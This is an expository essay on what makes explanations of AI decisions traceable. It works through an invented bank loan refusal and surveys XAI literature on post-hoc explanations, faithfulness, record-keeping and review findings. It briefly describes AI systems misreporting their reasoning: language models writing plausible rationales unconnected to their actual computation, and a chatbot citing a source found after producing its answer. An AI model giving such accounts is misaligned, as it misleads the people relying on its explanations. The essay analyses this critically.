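# Traceability of Explanations in AI Systems

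## What an AI explanation is made of

An explanation of an AI output is the information a system gives a person, in words, numbers or pictures, about why it produced that output. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) design and test such explanations, mostly for decisions that matter to people, such as decisions about diagnoses, bail, job applications and loans.

A loan applicant earns 30,000 dollars a year and owes 24,000. The income figure comes from the application form, and the debt figure comes from the applicant's file at a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' records on borrowers. The bank's system estimates a 31 percent chance that the applicant will fail to repay. The bank refuses the loan because it turns down everyone above 25 percent. It gives one reason in its letter: "your income is low relative to your existing debt". This explanation is traceable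 if the reader can follow it back to what it is based on and check it there.

The applicant is invented, but the letter is typical of real ones. US law requires lenders to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that those reasons must reflect what the model did, even where the model is too complicated to read. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, publishes sample refusal notices in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. One of the two dozen tick-boxes there, "Excessive obligations in relation to income", closely matches the bank's sentence.

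### Why the output comes without reasons

In machine learning, a model is a program that turns inputs into an output using numbers that a training procedure, rather than a programmer, has set. The bank's developers begin with records of past loans, which show what each borrower earned and owed and whether they repaid. The developers choose a type of calculation but leave some of its numbers, called parameters, open. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to fit the model's estimates to the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The philosopher Carlos Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), traces the difficulty to this step. Developers choose the architecture, the algorithm and the data, but they do not normally decide the parameters' final values, so they do not fully decide how the model solves the problem.

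With a small model this hardly matters. Logistic regression is a standard statistical formula, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses it as an example of a credit-scoring method that people can understand. A version with a single input might look like this:

z = −2.8 + 2.5 × (debt ÷ income)

chance of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

For the applicant, debt divided by income is 0.8, so z is −0.8 and the estimated chance of default is 31 percent. Anyone with a calculator can repeat the calculation and see that with debts of about 20,400 dollars, the estimate would have been just under 25 percent and the bank would have lent. The reason given in the letter is the only factor in the formula.

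Suppose from here on that the bank instead uses a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees whose estimates the program averages. Each tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about some twenty inputs. The forest also returns 31 percent, and nothing else. Debt may appear at a thousand branching points, raising the estimate after some questions and lowering it after others, so the developer can print every branch and still be unable to say why this applicant got this number. Zednik makes the general point that because parameters interact nonlinearly, knowing each value is not enough to understand the whole. Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, he calls a system opaque to a particular person at a particular time when that person does not know the elements that would explain its behaviour. A printout of the forest might help the developer a little, but it would not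 help the applicant.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have the same problem at the scale of billions of parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) attribute this to standard training, which ties no human-readable quantity to the computation that makes the prediction. Asking the model for its reasons does not solve the problem, because it can write a plausible line of reasoning that has no connection with how it reached the answer.

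### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

A bank that needs reasons for a random forest's outputs can switch to a model simple enough to read, or keep the forest and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate step produces after the model has given its output.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for replacing black box models with interpretable ones. She criticizes explanations that consist of a second, simpler model imitating the first. Such an imitation must be wrong somewhere, she reasons, because a perfect one would make the original redundant. If it agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

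Her better argument, to my mind the one that matters most for tracing, does not depend on the error rate at all.

Two models can agree on every output while using different inputs. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. It uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race, an imitation could reproduce its predictions with a rule about race. The loan letter could fail in the same way. The forest may have based its refusals mainly on a run of recent credit inquiries, which heavily indebted people tend to have. A sentence about debt and income would then fit the bank's refusals very well but name the wrong cause.

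Rudin disputes the usual defence of complicated models, that they predict better, for data in tables with meaningful columns. She points to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. It uses more than 130 factors but is no more accurate than three if-then rules based on little more than age and past offences. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) agrees about tables but makes an exception for images and language. It cites Rudin's work for the point and adds no measurement of its own. Steerling-8B, a language model built by Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs, weakens the exception for language. It passes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts and links each output to input words, concepts and training data. It scores within about 10 percent of the benchmark average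 of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Loan records are tables, so a bank would have some difficulty arguing that it needs the forest for accuracy.

Still, the line between the two kinds of model is less clear than Rudin's title suggests. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, prefer a continuum, because a formula that is plain to a statistician may be close to a black box for everyone else. Rudin herself counts a proprietary model as a black box, however simple it is inside. An explanation's appearance also doesn't show how it was produced. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations come about, observes that a rule on a screen may be the rule that made the prediction or one that an analyst fitted to the model's outputs afterwards.

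### Evidence, interpretation and interface

Rizzo and colleagues divide explanations of any kind of model into two components, evidence and an interpretation of that evidence. In their account, an interface then presents the explanation to the user.

Evidence is objective information drawn from the model, such as its parameters or its outputs for a set of inputs. In the notation of Rizzo and colleagues, a procedure ξ extracts the evidence e from the input x, the prediction ŷ and the model M, so that e = ξ(x, ŷ, M). An interpretation g gives the evidence a meaning and produces the explanation, E = g(e, x, ŷ, M). They regard an interpretation as a hypothesis about how the model uses the evidence, so it can be tested and can be false. An explanation interface is the part of a system where users see and explore explanations. Rizzo and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the format in which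 an explanation reaches its user, such as a plot or text, for example a letter to a loan applicant.

In the one-input formula, the evidence is the pair of numbers −2.8 and 2.5, which cover the entire model. The interpretation, which nobody disputes, is that 2.5 measures how strongly debt relative to income raises the estimate.

Attention weights are numbers inside many language models that set how much each word of the input contributes to the next stage of the calculation. Rizzo and colleagues report that later research disproved the natural interpretation that a high weight marks an important word. A reader who traced an explanation based on that interpretation to its evidence would find real weights from the model's computation but would still misunderstand the model.

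In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) show each step in producing an explanation for a random forest like the bank's. They trained their forest on German loan applications from the 1970s. For each refused applicant, they computed SHAP values, a form of feature attribution, which divides responsibility for an output among the inputs. They gave a language model the three largest values, the applicant's data and typical figures for accepted applicants, and had it write a letter explaining the refusal. One letter listed the length of the loan as the main factor, at 48 months compared with an average of around 18 among approved applicants.

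In Rizzo and colleagues' analysis, the evidence in the original version of SHAP is a set of the model's predictions for inputs close to the applicant's. The interpretation is that a simple sum, with one term for each input variable, behaves like the model near the applicant's inputs. TreeSHAP, the variant that Van den Bulck and colleagues used, reads the structure of the trees, so *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes too far when it says that post-hoc methods in general have "no formal connection to the original model". But the letter can be wrong even when the scores are correct, because writing it is a separate step. The language models in Van den Bulck and colleagues' experiments sometimes wrote plausible but false statements, which particular values in the applicant's data triggered.

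Calling a value "low" also requires choosing what to compare it with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains refusals by comparing the applicant with people who passed. Changing the comparison group to passing applicants with more similar late-payment records made revolving credit, such as card balances, the largest contribution. The official commentary on the US rules describes comparisons with applicants at or just above the passing score and with all applicants. Two careful lenders could therefore give the same person different reasons for the same score.

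Rizzo and colleagues suggest scoring an explanation by taking each step of the model's computation, multiplying how far the evidence bears on that step by how accurately the interpretation describes it, and adding up the results. They give no such scores for real systems, and they concede that the literature lacks formal proofs of accuracy. Their framework is useful for locating faults, because a wrong number, a wrong reading of a correct number and a misleading sentence need different repairs.

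### What the bank's sentence could rest on

"Your income is low relative to your existing debt" has at least five things behind it.

- The applicant's two figures, 30,000 and 24,000 dollars. A payslip and a few loan statements are enough to check them.
- The credit file that supplied the debt figure. It may still list a loan that the applicant has paid off. The CFPB's sample notices name the bureau and tell applicants that they can get a free copy of their report within 60 days and dispute errors in it.
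- The past loans from which the model learned what tends to precede default. The CFPB's sample letter for scored applications mentions "analyses of repayment histories of large numbers of customers" and gives no detail about those customers.
- The bank's lending policy. The 25 percent limit is a decision by people at the bank, and at 35 percent the same applicant would have got the loan. Van den Bulck and colleagues happened to use 25 percent for their German data as well, for a reason remote from banking: they set their limits so as to have enough refusals to analyse.
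- The computation itself, meaning the route through the forest from the inputs to 31 percent, and whether debt and income really did more than anything else to raise the estimate.

A check on one of these can succeed while a check on another fails. Both figures could be right and the credit file accurate, and the sentence would still be false if the forest's output had depended on something else. The CFPB's guidance covers that case by forbidding a lender to tick the closest reason on the form if it is not the factor the lender used. But the same guidance lets the lender leave out how or why a factor counted, so a letter can comply by saying "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", which gives its reader very little to follow.

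### Who might follow the trace

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett et al., 2018) sorts the people around a machine learning system by role, and one of its scenarios is a loan application. Four kinds of reader matter most for the bank's letter.

The applicant knows their own income and debts best, so they can check both figures and challenge the credit file. They cannot see the forest or the past loans, but they will probably care more about what would change the answer.

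A loan officer can compare the figures with the documents and confirm that the bank applied its own limit. The officer may also know something missing from the data, such as a new job starting next month. How much that helps depends on the officer's authority. In the scenario Tomsett and colleagues describe, senior staff set the decision rule in advance, and the employee who meets the applicant only passes on the result.

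Only the developer can readily work on the computation by rerunning the forest with a lower debt figure to see whether the estimate changes, and by looking for faults in the training records. An auditor from a regulator or the bank, if given access to the system, can test whether the reasons in a thousand letters match the factors that drove the corresponding scores, and whether the limit was the same for everybody.

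These readers do not all want the same thing. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand too well, which gives the lender a motive to withhold some links. Zhong's proposal would at least preserve those links. Each claim would carry a record of its source, the operation that produced it, its assumptions and its limitations, and the letter would present a selection suited to its reader. Zhong has applied the scheme on paper to published methods but has not tried it on users.

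For the loan officer, this is largely about trust, meaning the willingness to rely on the system's output. That trust is well founded when the officer relies on the output where it is right and not where it is wrong. For the applicant and the auditor, it is more about accountability, which means that an identifiable party must answer for the decision and can face consequences or have to correct it.

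## What traceability means, and what it is confused with

A bank that promises its applicants, loan officers and auditors "traceable" decisions could mean that it keeps good records, that an expert could reconstruct how an application led to a refusal, or only that it knows how often its model is wrong. Writers on AI use the word in all these ways and often don't say which they mean. Writers in two older fields have used it more carefully.

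### Measurement and software

When a laboratory reports that a steel bar is 100.02 millimetres long, that figure is traceable if an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, usually a national or international standard. A calibration compares an instrument with a standard whose value is better known. The laboratory has compared its gauge with a reference block, another laboratory has compared the block with a more accurate standard, and so on up to the definition of the metre. *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters, 2021) explains the rules that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows, several of which also apply well to explanations.

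Only a measurement result can be traceable, not an instrument or a laboratory. A laboratory that sends a gauge to NIST for calibration must therefore also document how it used the gauge to get the result. Each comparison in the chain adds some uncertainty, and traceability puts no limit on the total. A length measured to the nearest centimetre can be traceable but too imprecise for building an engine. A traceable result can also be mistaken. The supplier of a result must support the claim that it is traceable, and the user must judge that claim.

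Even a count needs references. Possolo and colleagues point out that to count one type of white blood cell in a blood sample, a laboratory needs one standard for what qualifies as that type of cell and another for the number. Likewise, the loan applicant's "existing debt" of 24,000 dollars depends on someone's rule about what counts as debt.

Software engineers trace requirements, which are statements of what a program must do, such as "Refuse every applicant whose estimated risk is above 25 percent." They trace a requirement back to the person who asked for it and their reasons, and forward to the code that carries it out and the tests that check the code. Gotel and Finkelstein (1994), in *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem*, drew on studies involving more than 100 practitioners and separated what happens before a requirement enters the written specification from what happens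 afterwards. They found that most of the problems people blamed on poor traceability came from the earlier stage. Similarly, the sentence in the loan letter is easy to trace to a credit file but hard to trace to whatever made the random forest return 31 percent.

### Good records or a causal chain

For AI, the most influential wording comes from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel set up by the European Commission. It published its ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). According to the passage on traceability, which the research project PANELFIT reproduces in its own guidelines, developers should document the data sets and processes behind a system's decisions "to the best possible standard", including how they gathered and labelled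 the data and which algorithms they used. They should also document the decisions themselves. The purpose is to find out why a decision was wrong and so prevent future mistakes.

Here, traceability means record-keeping. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* similarly requires traceability of data sets, processes and decisions so that people can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. The expert group puts traceability under transparency, while the OECD puts it under accountability. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* (Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026), a review of the rules for AI that reads medical images, puts it under comprehensibility. These sources seem to agree more on the value of traceability than on its purpose.

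*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) sets a much stricter standard: a system is traceable when an outside auditor can work through everything that caused a decision, from input to output. No system that relies on a black box meets this definition. A system made entirely of readable parts can also fail because it is too big, as the bank's forest does.

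A bank with perfect records of its data, its model and every refusal would therefore satisfy the expert group but fail the auditor's test. Some systems fall between these two cases. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that engineers can find the source of an error more easily in a car with separate modules for perception, planning and control than in one where a single neural network does nearly everything. With separate modules, engineers may be able to establish that the perception module missed a pedestrian without knowing why it did.

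Both definitions apply to a system or to the organisation that runs it. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) comes closer to tracing explanations. Gulaya develops software that builds a profile of a person from their writings, which a language model then uses to predict how that person would respond to new situations. The paper distinguishes two kinds of traceability. Fact-level traceability lets a user find out where a claim about the person came from, and reasoning-level traceability lets the user find out why the system treats that claim as true of the person.

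The reasoning-level trace has four steps. The user picks a claim in the output to check, finds the profile statement that justified it, such as "spiritual integrity over social cost", then finds the facts behind that statement, and finally the passages those facts came from. The trace also works in the other direction, as it does for software requirements. If the user corrects a fact, the statements that depend on it change, and so do later answers.

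### A definition and four tests

A trace link connects one statement in an explanation to the input, record, document or computing step that the statement is based on. An explanation is traceable when its statements have trace links that its intended reader can follow and check. As in measurement, traceability is a property of each individual result, so one of the bank's letters can be traceable while the next is not. Explanations can also be more or less traceable, and four tests make the degree easier to judge.

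- Coverage: how many of the statements have a link?
- Resolvability: can the intended reader open the target and find the relevant part?
- Support: does the target bear the statement out?
- Faithfulness: did the target really influence the output?

Coverage describes the whole explanation, while the other tests apply to each link. If an explanation makes n statements and k of them have links, its coverage is k ÷ n. A given reader can fully trace at most that share of the statements, and usually a smaller one, because a link may not open, may not support its statement, or may lead to something that had no influence.

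When a bank gives "Your income is low relative to your existing debt" as its reason for refusing an application, it makes four statements. The table shows where a link from each statement could lead and how well that link would serve the applicant reading it.

| Statement | Possible target | Can the applicant open it? | Does it bear the statement out? | Did it influence the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
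| Income is 30,000 dollars | Application form | Yes | Yes | Unknown without reruns |
| Debt is 24,000 dollars | Credit file | Yes, on request | Yes, even if the file is out of date | Unknown without reruns |
| That income is low for that debt | Figures for a comparison group | Only if the bank sends them | Depends on the group | No, and it need not have |
| This is why the bank refused | Record of the forest's run, and the 25 percent limit | The limit, but hardly the run | Only if debt and income raised the estimate most | Yes, if the record is of the run that scored this applicant |

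If the letter names the credit bureau and gives no other source, its coverage is one in four. If the bank adds the missing links, coverage is complete. But an auditor with access to the system can use the record of the forest's run and the applicant still can't, so the letter is more traceable for the auditor.

A source can support a statement that is false. If the credit file still lists a loan that the applicant has paid off, the file supports the figure of 24,000 dollars even though the figure is wrong. The applicant could follow the chain of records further, to the lender's own ledger and perhaps beyond. Metrologists know where their chains end because they have agreed on the metre, but nobody has settled where the chain behind a loan refusal ends. It would be sensible to stop at a record that the reader has some way to dispute.

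Faithfulness matters only for statements that claim, or let the reader assume, that something helped produce the output. Figures for a comparison group can explain what "low" means even though they played no part in the applicant's score. But the letter presents the debt figure as a cause, so faithfulness matters for that statement.

To test the sentence, the developer could halve the debt to 12,000 dollars and run the forest again. If the estimate falls, debt had some influence, though not necessarily the most. If it stays at 31 percent, the sentence looks false, and the forest may have relied on the applicant's recent credit inquiries instead. But heavy debt and many inquiries might each be enough to produce a high estimate, in which case changing only one would not change the output. The developer would have to vary both, separately and together, before deciding whether the sentence is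 false.

The tests also cannot detect omissions, because they apply only to what an explanation states. A letter could link every word about debt, leave out the inquiries altogether, and still have perfect coverage. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, an article on the ethics of AI in medicine, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) observe that what a program omits from a summary of a consultation can matter as much as what it includes. They want clinicians to know what the program may have left out or reworded.

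### Six terms that people use for the same thing

Transparency is the broadest term. Kuznietsov and colleagues treat it as the result of many measures, including documentation, standards and risk assessments. A bank could be unusually transparent by publishing its forest's code, its error rates and a description of the training data, yet its refusal letters could still give the applicant no way to trace the sentence about debt to anything it was based on.

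Under the definition that Kuznietsov and colleagues use, a system is explainable if it accompanies its output with something in the form of an explanation. The explanation should convey the reasoning intelligibly, but they accept that it may not reflect the causal chain accurately. The bank's letter would meet this definition even without a single link. They also define justifiability, which is easy to confuse with explainability or traceability. People can justify an output if they can explain why it was a good one, whether or not they know how the system computed it. A loan officer who defends the refusal by pointing to the applicant's debts has justified it, but may not know how the forest produced it.

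Faithfulness is one of the four tests, so an explanation that fails it is not fully traceable. But an explanation can be faithful and still fail the other three. If the bank had used the one-input formula, debt relative to income would have been the only factor in the estimate. The letter's sentence would then have been faithful even if the applicant had no link to follow and had to trust the bank.

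A system is auditable if an examiner can investigate it and reach a judgment. For example, an auditor could submit a thousand pairs of invented applications, identical except for the applicant's age, and compare the refusal rates. This may uncover discrimination without the auditor reading or tracing any refusal letters.

A statement is verifiable if someone can establish that it is true, by any means. The applicant can confirm from their own papers that their income is low for their debts, without a link from the bank. But if a link leads to an entry in the credit file from a lender that has since closed and left no ledger, the applicant can trace the figure but can't verify it.

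Reproducibility means getting the same output again from the same inputs and system. The forest will return 31 percent every time, but repeating the calculation does not show which inputs were responsible. Some systems' outputs are also hard to reproduce. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) mentions algorithms whose execution changes with knowledge accumulated from earlier runs. A bank could not repeat a calculation by such a system unless it had kept a copy of the system from that day, although links to a saved record of the calculation might still work.

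### Whether tracing comes before explaining

Sources disagree about whether explainability depends on traceability or the reverse. Parchmann and colleagues call traceability "a precondition for explainability" because it supplies information about a system's operation that a black box otherwise hides. The expert group, as reported by PANELFIT, makes the weaker claim that traceability "facilitates auditability as well as explainability". Omeljančiuk and colleagues want decisions to be "traceable and, as far as possible, explainable", which makes traceability the minimum when a full explanation is not possible. Kuznietsov and colleagues instead expect explanation methods to increase transparency, which "could enable traceability" and help regulators assess liability after an accident.

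Most of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what each of them means by the word.

For the expert group, traceability consists mainly of records, and these do come before explanations in time. But they are a precondition only of explanations that somebody can check. A language model can write a fluent refusal letter for a bank that has kept no records, though the bank would have no means of checking it.

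The idea that traceability is a minimum is harder to defend. Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that traceability should let people reconstruct a decision by retracing key points in the system's reasoning. That is at least as demanding as explaining the decision, so it can hardly serve as a fallback when explanation fails. Traceability becomes a minimum only if the word shifts to mean something easier, as it does in their article for medical images.

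Under Kuznietsov and colleagues' definition, a system that relies on a black box is never traceable. A post-hoc explanation leaves the black box in place, so it can't provide traceability in their sense, but methods that replace the black box with a readable model could. The promise in their introduction must depend either on those methods or on a looser meaning of traceability, perhaps that investigators could work out which part of the car failed.

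The expert group's text is also inconsistent. It first presents traceability as an aid to explainability, then states in the next paragraph that technical explainability requires decisions that people can understand and trace. Tracing can't be both a separate aid to explainability and a part of it unless the word has changed meaning.

A trace link connects a statement in an explanation to a record, so both must exist before the link can be made. A bank that keeps excellent files has the records needed for tracing, but if it sends an applicant no reasons, the applicant has no explanation to trace.

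### Where the definition is hard to apply

Kirat and colleagues distinguish three levels of technical explanation. A complete log may look like the ideal of traceability, but it is the most basic level. It lists each step an algorithm performs between receiving an input and delivering an output. A logical explanation adds the reason for each step. An argumentative explanation gives the ultimate grounds for the result, which are the data and the procedure. In their example, the outcome of an election depends on both the ballots and the method of counting them.

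Suppose the bank's forest has 400 trees and each applies ten tests to reach an estimate. The log for one applicant then contains 4,000 test results. Every line is accurate and contributed to the 31 percent, so the log is fully faithful. Yet an applicant who wants to check "low relative to your existing debt" will find no line that corresponds to it. Kirat and colleagues say that mostly only coding specialists can interpret such logs, and with a forest even a specialist may only be able to confirm that the arithmetic is right. Resolvability therefore has to mean more than being able to open a file. The log contains possible targets, but someone still has to connect the sentence to the lines that bear on it.

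Moving up to the argumentative level would give the applicant a readable explanation. It would list the applicant's figures and say that the forest averages the estimates of its trees and that the bank refuses anyone above 25 percent. All of this is true and easy to check, but it leaves out which figures mattered. Kirat and colleagues concede that this kind of explanation has problems when part of the algorithm is a black box.

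A citation can also point to a genuine source that played no part in the output. Suppose the bank gives its loan officers a chatbot. An officer asks about the refusal, and the chatbot cites a paragraph of the lending policy on heavily indebted applicants. The officer can open the paragraph, and it contains the rule that the chatbot described. But the chatbot may have produced its answer first and searched for a matching paragraph afterwards. In that case, the citation passes on coverage, resolvability and support but fails on faithfulness.

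An officer who wanted to know the bank's policy has received a good answer, but one who wanted to know why the system refused this applicant has been misled, and the genuine source makes the error more convincing. To find out whether the paragraph affected the system's answer, somebody has to remove or alter it and see whether the answer changes, because reading it more carefully will not show this.

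Gulaya ran an experiment of this type on the profiles, using 14 historical figures who had written autobiographies. A panel of language models scored the predictions from 1 to 5. Predictions scored 0.35 points higher with the right person's profile than with no profile, and 0.25 points lower with a deliberately mismatched one. The content of a profile evidently influences the answers. But profiles assigned at random still raised the score by 0.15, so some of the benefit did not require evidence about the right person. These averages also don't show whether a particular statement in a profile shaped a particular answer, which a user who follows the four steps from claim to source needs to know.

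The last case is the image classifier. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want traceability adjusted to what each kind of system can offer and what the clinician needs. For tools that analyse medical images, which are often the least transparent, they set the minimum at knowing the tool's validated performance, its known failure modes and the social make-up of its training population. Doctors should have this information because it helps them judge, for example, whether a tool trained mostly on data from younger patients is likely to work for an elderly one.

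But all of it is the same for every patient, so none of it connects the statement that this scan shows a tumour to anything in the scan. In Possolo and colleagues' terms, these are facts about the instrument, and only results are traceable.

Parchmann and colleagues describe a case where the difference mattered. A system for diagnosing COVID-19 from medical images reached high accuracy, but researchers then found that it relied on text markers in the images and the patients' positions rather than on signs of disease. Its performance fell significantly at another hospital. The low error rate would have given a doctor at the first hospital no reason for suspicion. A link from the diagnosis to the part of the image it was based on might have shown the doctor the text marker.

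The link might also have misled the doctor. A heatmap, the usual way to make such a link, colours the regions that influenced the output. Parchmann and colleagues warn that doctors find heatmaps trustworthy and may mistake a coloured scanner artefact for a sign of disease. Such a link can be faithful, because the artefact did influence the output, without supporting the output, because an artefact is no evidence of illness. A doctor who has only the error rate can't discover either fact, and calling the error rate "traceability" makes it easier to overlook what is missing.

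## What reviews of explanation design say about traceability

Some reviewers of explanation design make traceability a principle or a requirement, while others organise the whole field without it. Those who favour it agree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by the word. None of them supports the recommendation with an experiment that compared explanations with and without trace links.

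### A principle that is easy to satisfy

Of the reviews, *Approaching Principles of XAI*, by Ronge, Bauer and Rathgeber, ranks traceability highest, making "Traceability, Blaming" one of three principles behind current methods. The other two are computing edges, which means finding where a model's output would change, and dimensionality reduction, which means simplifying a model or its inputs enough for a person to understand them. The paper uses "traceability" for explanations of the model's computation and "blaming" for explanations that divide responsibility among the inputs. If the bank used one small decision tree, following the applicant from branch to branch would count as traceability. SHAP values for the applicant's debt, income and credit inquiries would count as blaming, which is more often called feature attribution.

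Ronge and colleagues derived these principles by reconstructing the history of explainable AI since the 1940s and sorting current methods by nine features, such as goal, target group and format. They picked telling examples instead of searching systematically, and they offer the principles as a basis for discussion.

This is a rather weak endorsement of traceability, because a method satisfies the principle by assigning responsibility to something, whether or not the assignment is correct. They themselves cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that some methods for highlighting the influential parts of an image did little more than pick out outlines, and that the result did not depend on the network's higher-level weights. Such a heatmap assigns responsibility to parts of the image but shows very little about what the network learned.

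The same examples show that some well-known methods have had little testing. LIME explains one output by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour around that case. Its inventors ran several studies with users, but tested their main goal, trust, only with simulated users. Researchers who trained a network to put the image features behind a classification into words ran no user study. Another team extracted a decision tree that imitated a black box and showed that people could read the tree, but did not show that reading it helped them understand the black box. Because of such gaps, Ronge and colleagues propose "Scientific Testing" as a principle for the future.

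Ronge and colleagues also recount that early expert systems, which applied rules written by people, could trace a conclusion to its rules, but specialists still found the explanations of little use. They therefore want explanations to fit the user's knowledge and the context, a principle they call "Embedment". They place documentation of the training procedure and data under this principle and not under traceability, which is what the European expert group calls such record-keeping. They quote a question about loans to show why the documentation matters: how can anyone assess the importance of salary if the model can only evaluate people with valid salaries?

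### Accountability and supply chains

In their review of explanation methods for self-driving cars, Kuznietsov and colleagues write that explainable AI may achieve "accountability through inquiry and traceability". They treat traceability as one means to accountability, which they call "essential" for showing that a car does not discriminate, for finding out why it failed and for legal proceedings. Discrimination is a practical worry because, in research they cite, pedestrian detection was more likely to miss children and people with darker skin.

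One review of explanation design for self-driving cars starts from general AI requirements, seven from the European expert group and seven from NIST, because nobody had published requirements specifically for AI in self-driving cars. It considers which of them apply to driving, then turns to the literature, using 84 publications that remained after filtering the results of a September 2023 search of three databases.

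Kuznietsov and colleagues did not collect these 84 publications to test the claim about traceability. They define five "sources of explanation" (interpretability, explainability, justifiability, traceability and transparency) and excluded papers that made no attempt to address any of them. A paper on interpretability could therefore be included without mentioning traceability. When they sorted the 84 by what each contributed to safety and trust, they found five categories, such as interpretable design and interpretable monitoring, but traceability was not among them.

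*Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) is a survey of explainability for systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists eight requirements for explanations that are new or have gained importance, and two of them, lineage and verifiability, concern tracing.

Lineage means tracking the data, algorithms and processes that led to a decision, and who supplied them. Schneider notes that researchers already had methods for identifying which data mattered, but had paid little attention to who provided the data. Providers are harder to trace when several companies contribute to one system. Suppose the bank's chatbot uses one company's model, which another company has adapted for finance, and looks up the bank's own documents. If it wrongly tells a loan officer that the limit is 20 percent, the error could come from the original model, the adaptation or the documents.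 Copyright lawsuits and new regulation give companies further reasons to keep such records.

Verifiability means an explanation should help the user check the output. If users have to take the explanation on trust, they may reject a correct answer because its explanation is wrong, or fail to notice a wrong answer. Schneider adds that the effort of checking is a key concern. This seems right, because a loan officer with forty applications won't spend an hour on each.

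These are reasons for wanting traceability, but Schneider does not measure what it achieves. The paper is a narrative review that deliberately leaves out the details of how to evaluate explanations and how people use them. Schneider also writes in the text that lineage "ensures that model decisions can be tracked to their origins", but in the summary table only that explanations "might include" such information.

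Other items on Schneider's list work against traceability. In a study of price negotiations, people asked a language model for its decision criteria and then used the answers to get better deals. Explanations can also give away commercially valuable information, because competitors can train their own models on a model's answers. Outsiders have no access to the internals or training data of the most widely used commercial models, so often only the provider could supply the lineage.

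### What practitioners ask for

A nurse deciding whether to follow a recommended dose may not care how a model computed it. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue that explainable AI describes how an algorithm reached its decision, which suits developers and auditors, but that practitioners want to know why the decision makes sense in terms of their own work. They call systems designed for that purpose "Explanatory AI" and expect language models to write most of the explanations.

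They derived five requirements and ten design principles from existing theory, interviews and observations. They selected literature on human explanation and the history of AI explanation by judgement, without a search string, date range or formal screening, and stopped adding sources on a principle once further ones agreed with those already included. They also interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care during their shifts, and interviewed six AI experts from their own professional network.

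The nursing staff preferred "concrete examples, not theoretical explanations" and wanted advice that sounded as if it came from a colleague. Some felt more confident after a short explanation even when they didn't fully understand the system's logic. None said they wanted to know how an algorithm works. Meske and colleagues take this to confirm that faithfulness to the algorithm is the wrong goal for explanations.

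Their silence is weak evidence for that conclusion, because only six people were involved and much of what they did ask for had little to do with AI outputs, such as videos on how to apply a bandage, translation, and help with phrasing their notes. One theme even points towards tracing. Documentation serves as justification or evidence in audits, and the researchers recorded that explainability could help to back up a decision "when something happens". A plausible story won't be enough then, because an auditor will want to see what the nurse relied on.

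Meske and colleagues also want to keep traceability. They argue that an explanation can make sense to its reader and still be false, contradict professional standards or misrepresent the model. They call faithfulness "fidelity", and they call the thing an explanation must be faithful to its "reference object". If a language model explains another model's output, the reference object is the other model's decision logic. If it explains medical knowledge and not another model's output, the reference object is the evidence it draws on, and its claims must remain traceable to those sources.

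Within these limits, the reviews allow considerable simplification. Leaving out a secondary factor makes an explanation less complete but not unfaithful, while giving a reason that the reference object doesn't support is never acceptable. The bank's letter could omit a small effect of the applicant's length of residence, but it could not give debt as the reason if the forest had relied on credit inquiries. Less simplification is acceptable as the stakes rise, and in high-stakes clinical decisions an explanation must be "demonstrably traceable to its reference object". If a system cannot verify an explanation, it should normally withhold it, mark it as unverified or show the source material instead.

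This review is more precise than the others discussed so far about what a shortened explanation must keep, but its empirical support is thin. The worry about traceability came from one AI expert, who said that risk increases as explanations move away from the raw numbers, because "you don't know where the information comes from". Meske and colleagues attribute the remark to "AI experts", in the plural, when they use it to justify a design principle. They have not built a system that follows their principles. One of their mock-ups, a medication checker, warns of a bleeding risk and refers to a drug database and the patient's current blood-clotting value. A nurse could follow both references, but the researchers have not tested the design with users.

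Their approach also leaves the bank with two explanations to reconcile. They suggest that a loan officer might need a feature-importance report for regulatory compliance and a separate narrative explanation for the applicant. Fidelity requires the two to agree, but it will be hard to tell whether they do unless each reason in the narrative points to an entry in the report.

### Reviews organised around the user

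The bank's designers could also use reviews that collect practical advice on explanation interfaces. Jung, Schuler and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of basic design recommendations for user-centered explanation interfaces*, searched six databases with medical decision support in mind. The search returned 755 results, and they kept 47 articles, 11 of which were about healthcare. They extracted 240 recommendations, condensed them to 64, and grouped these under five questions, such as what information to provide and how to evaluate an interface.

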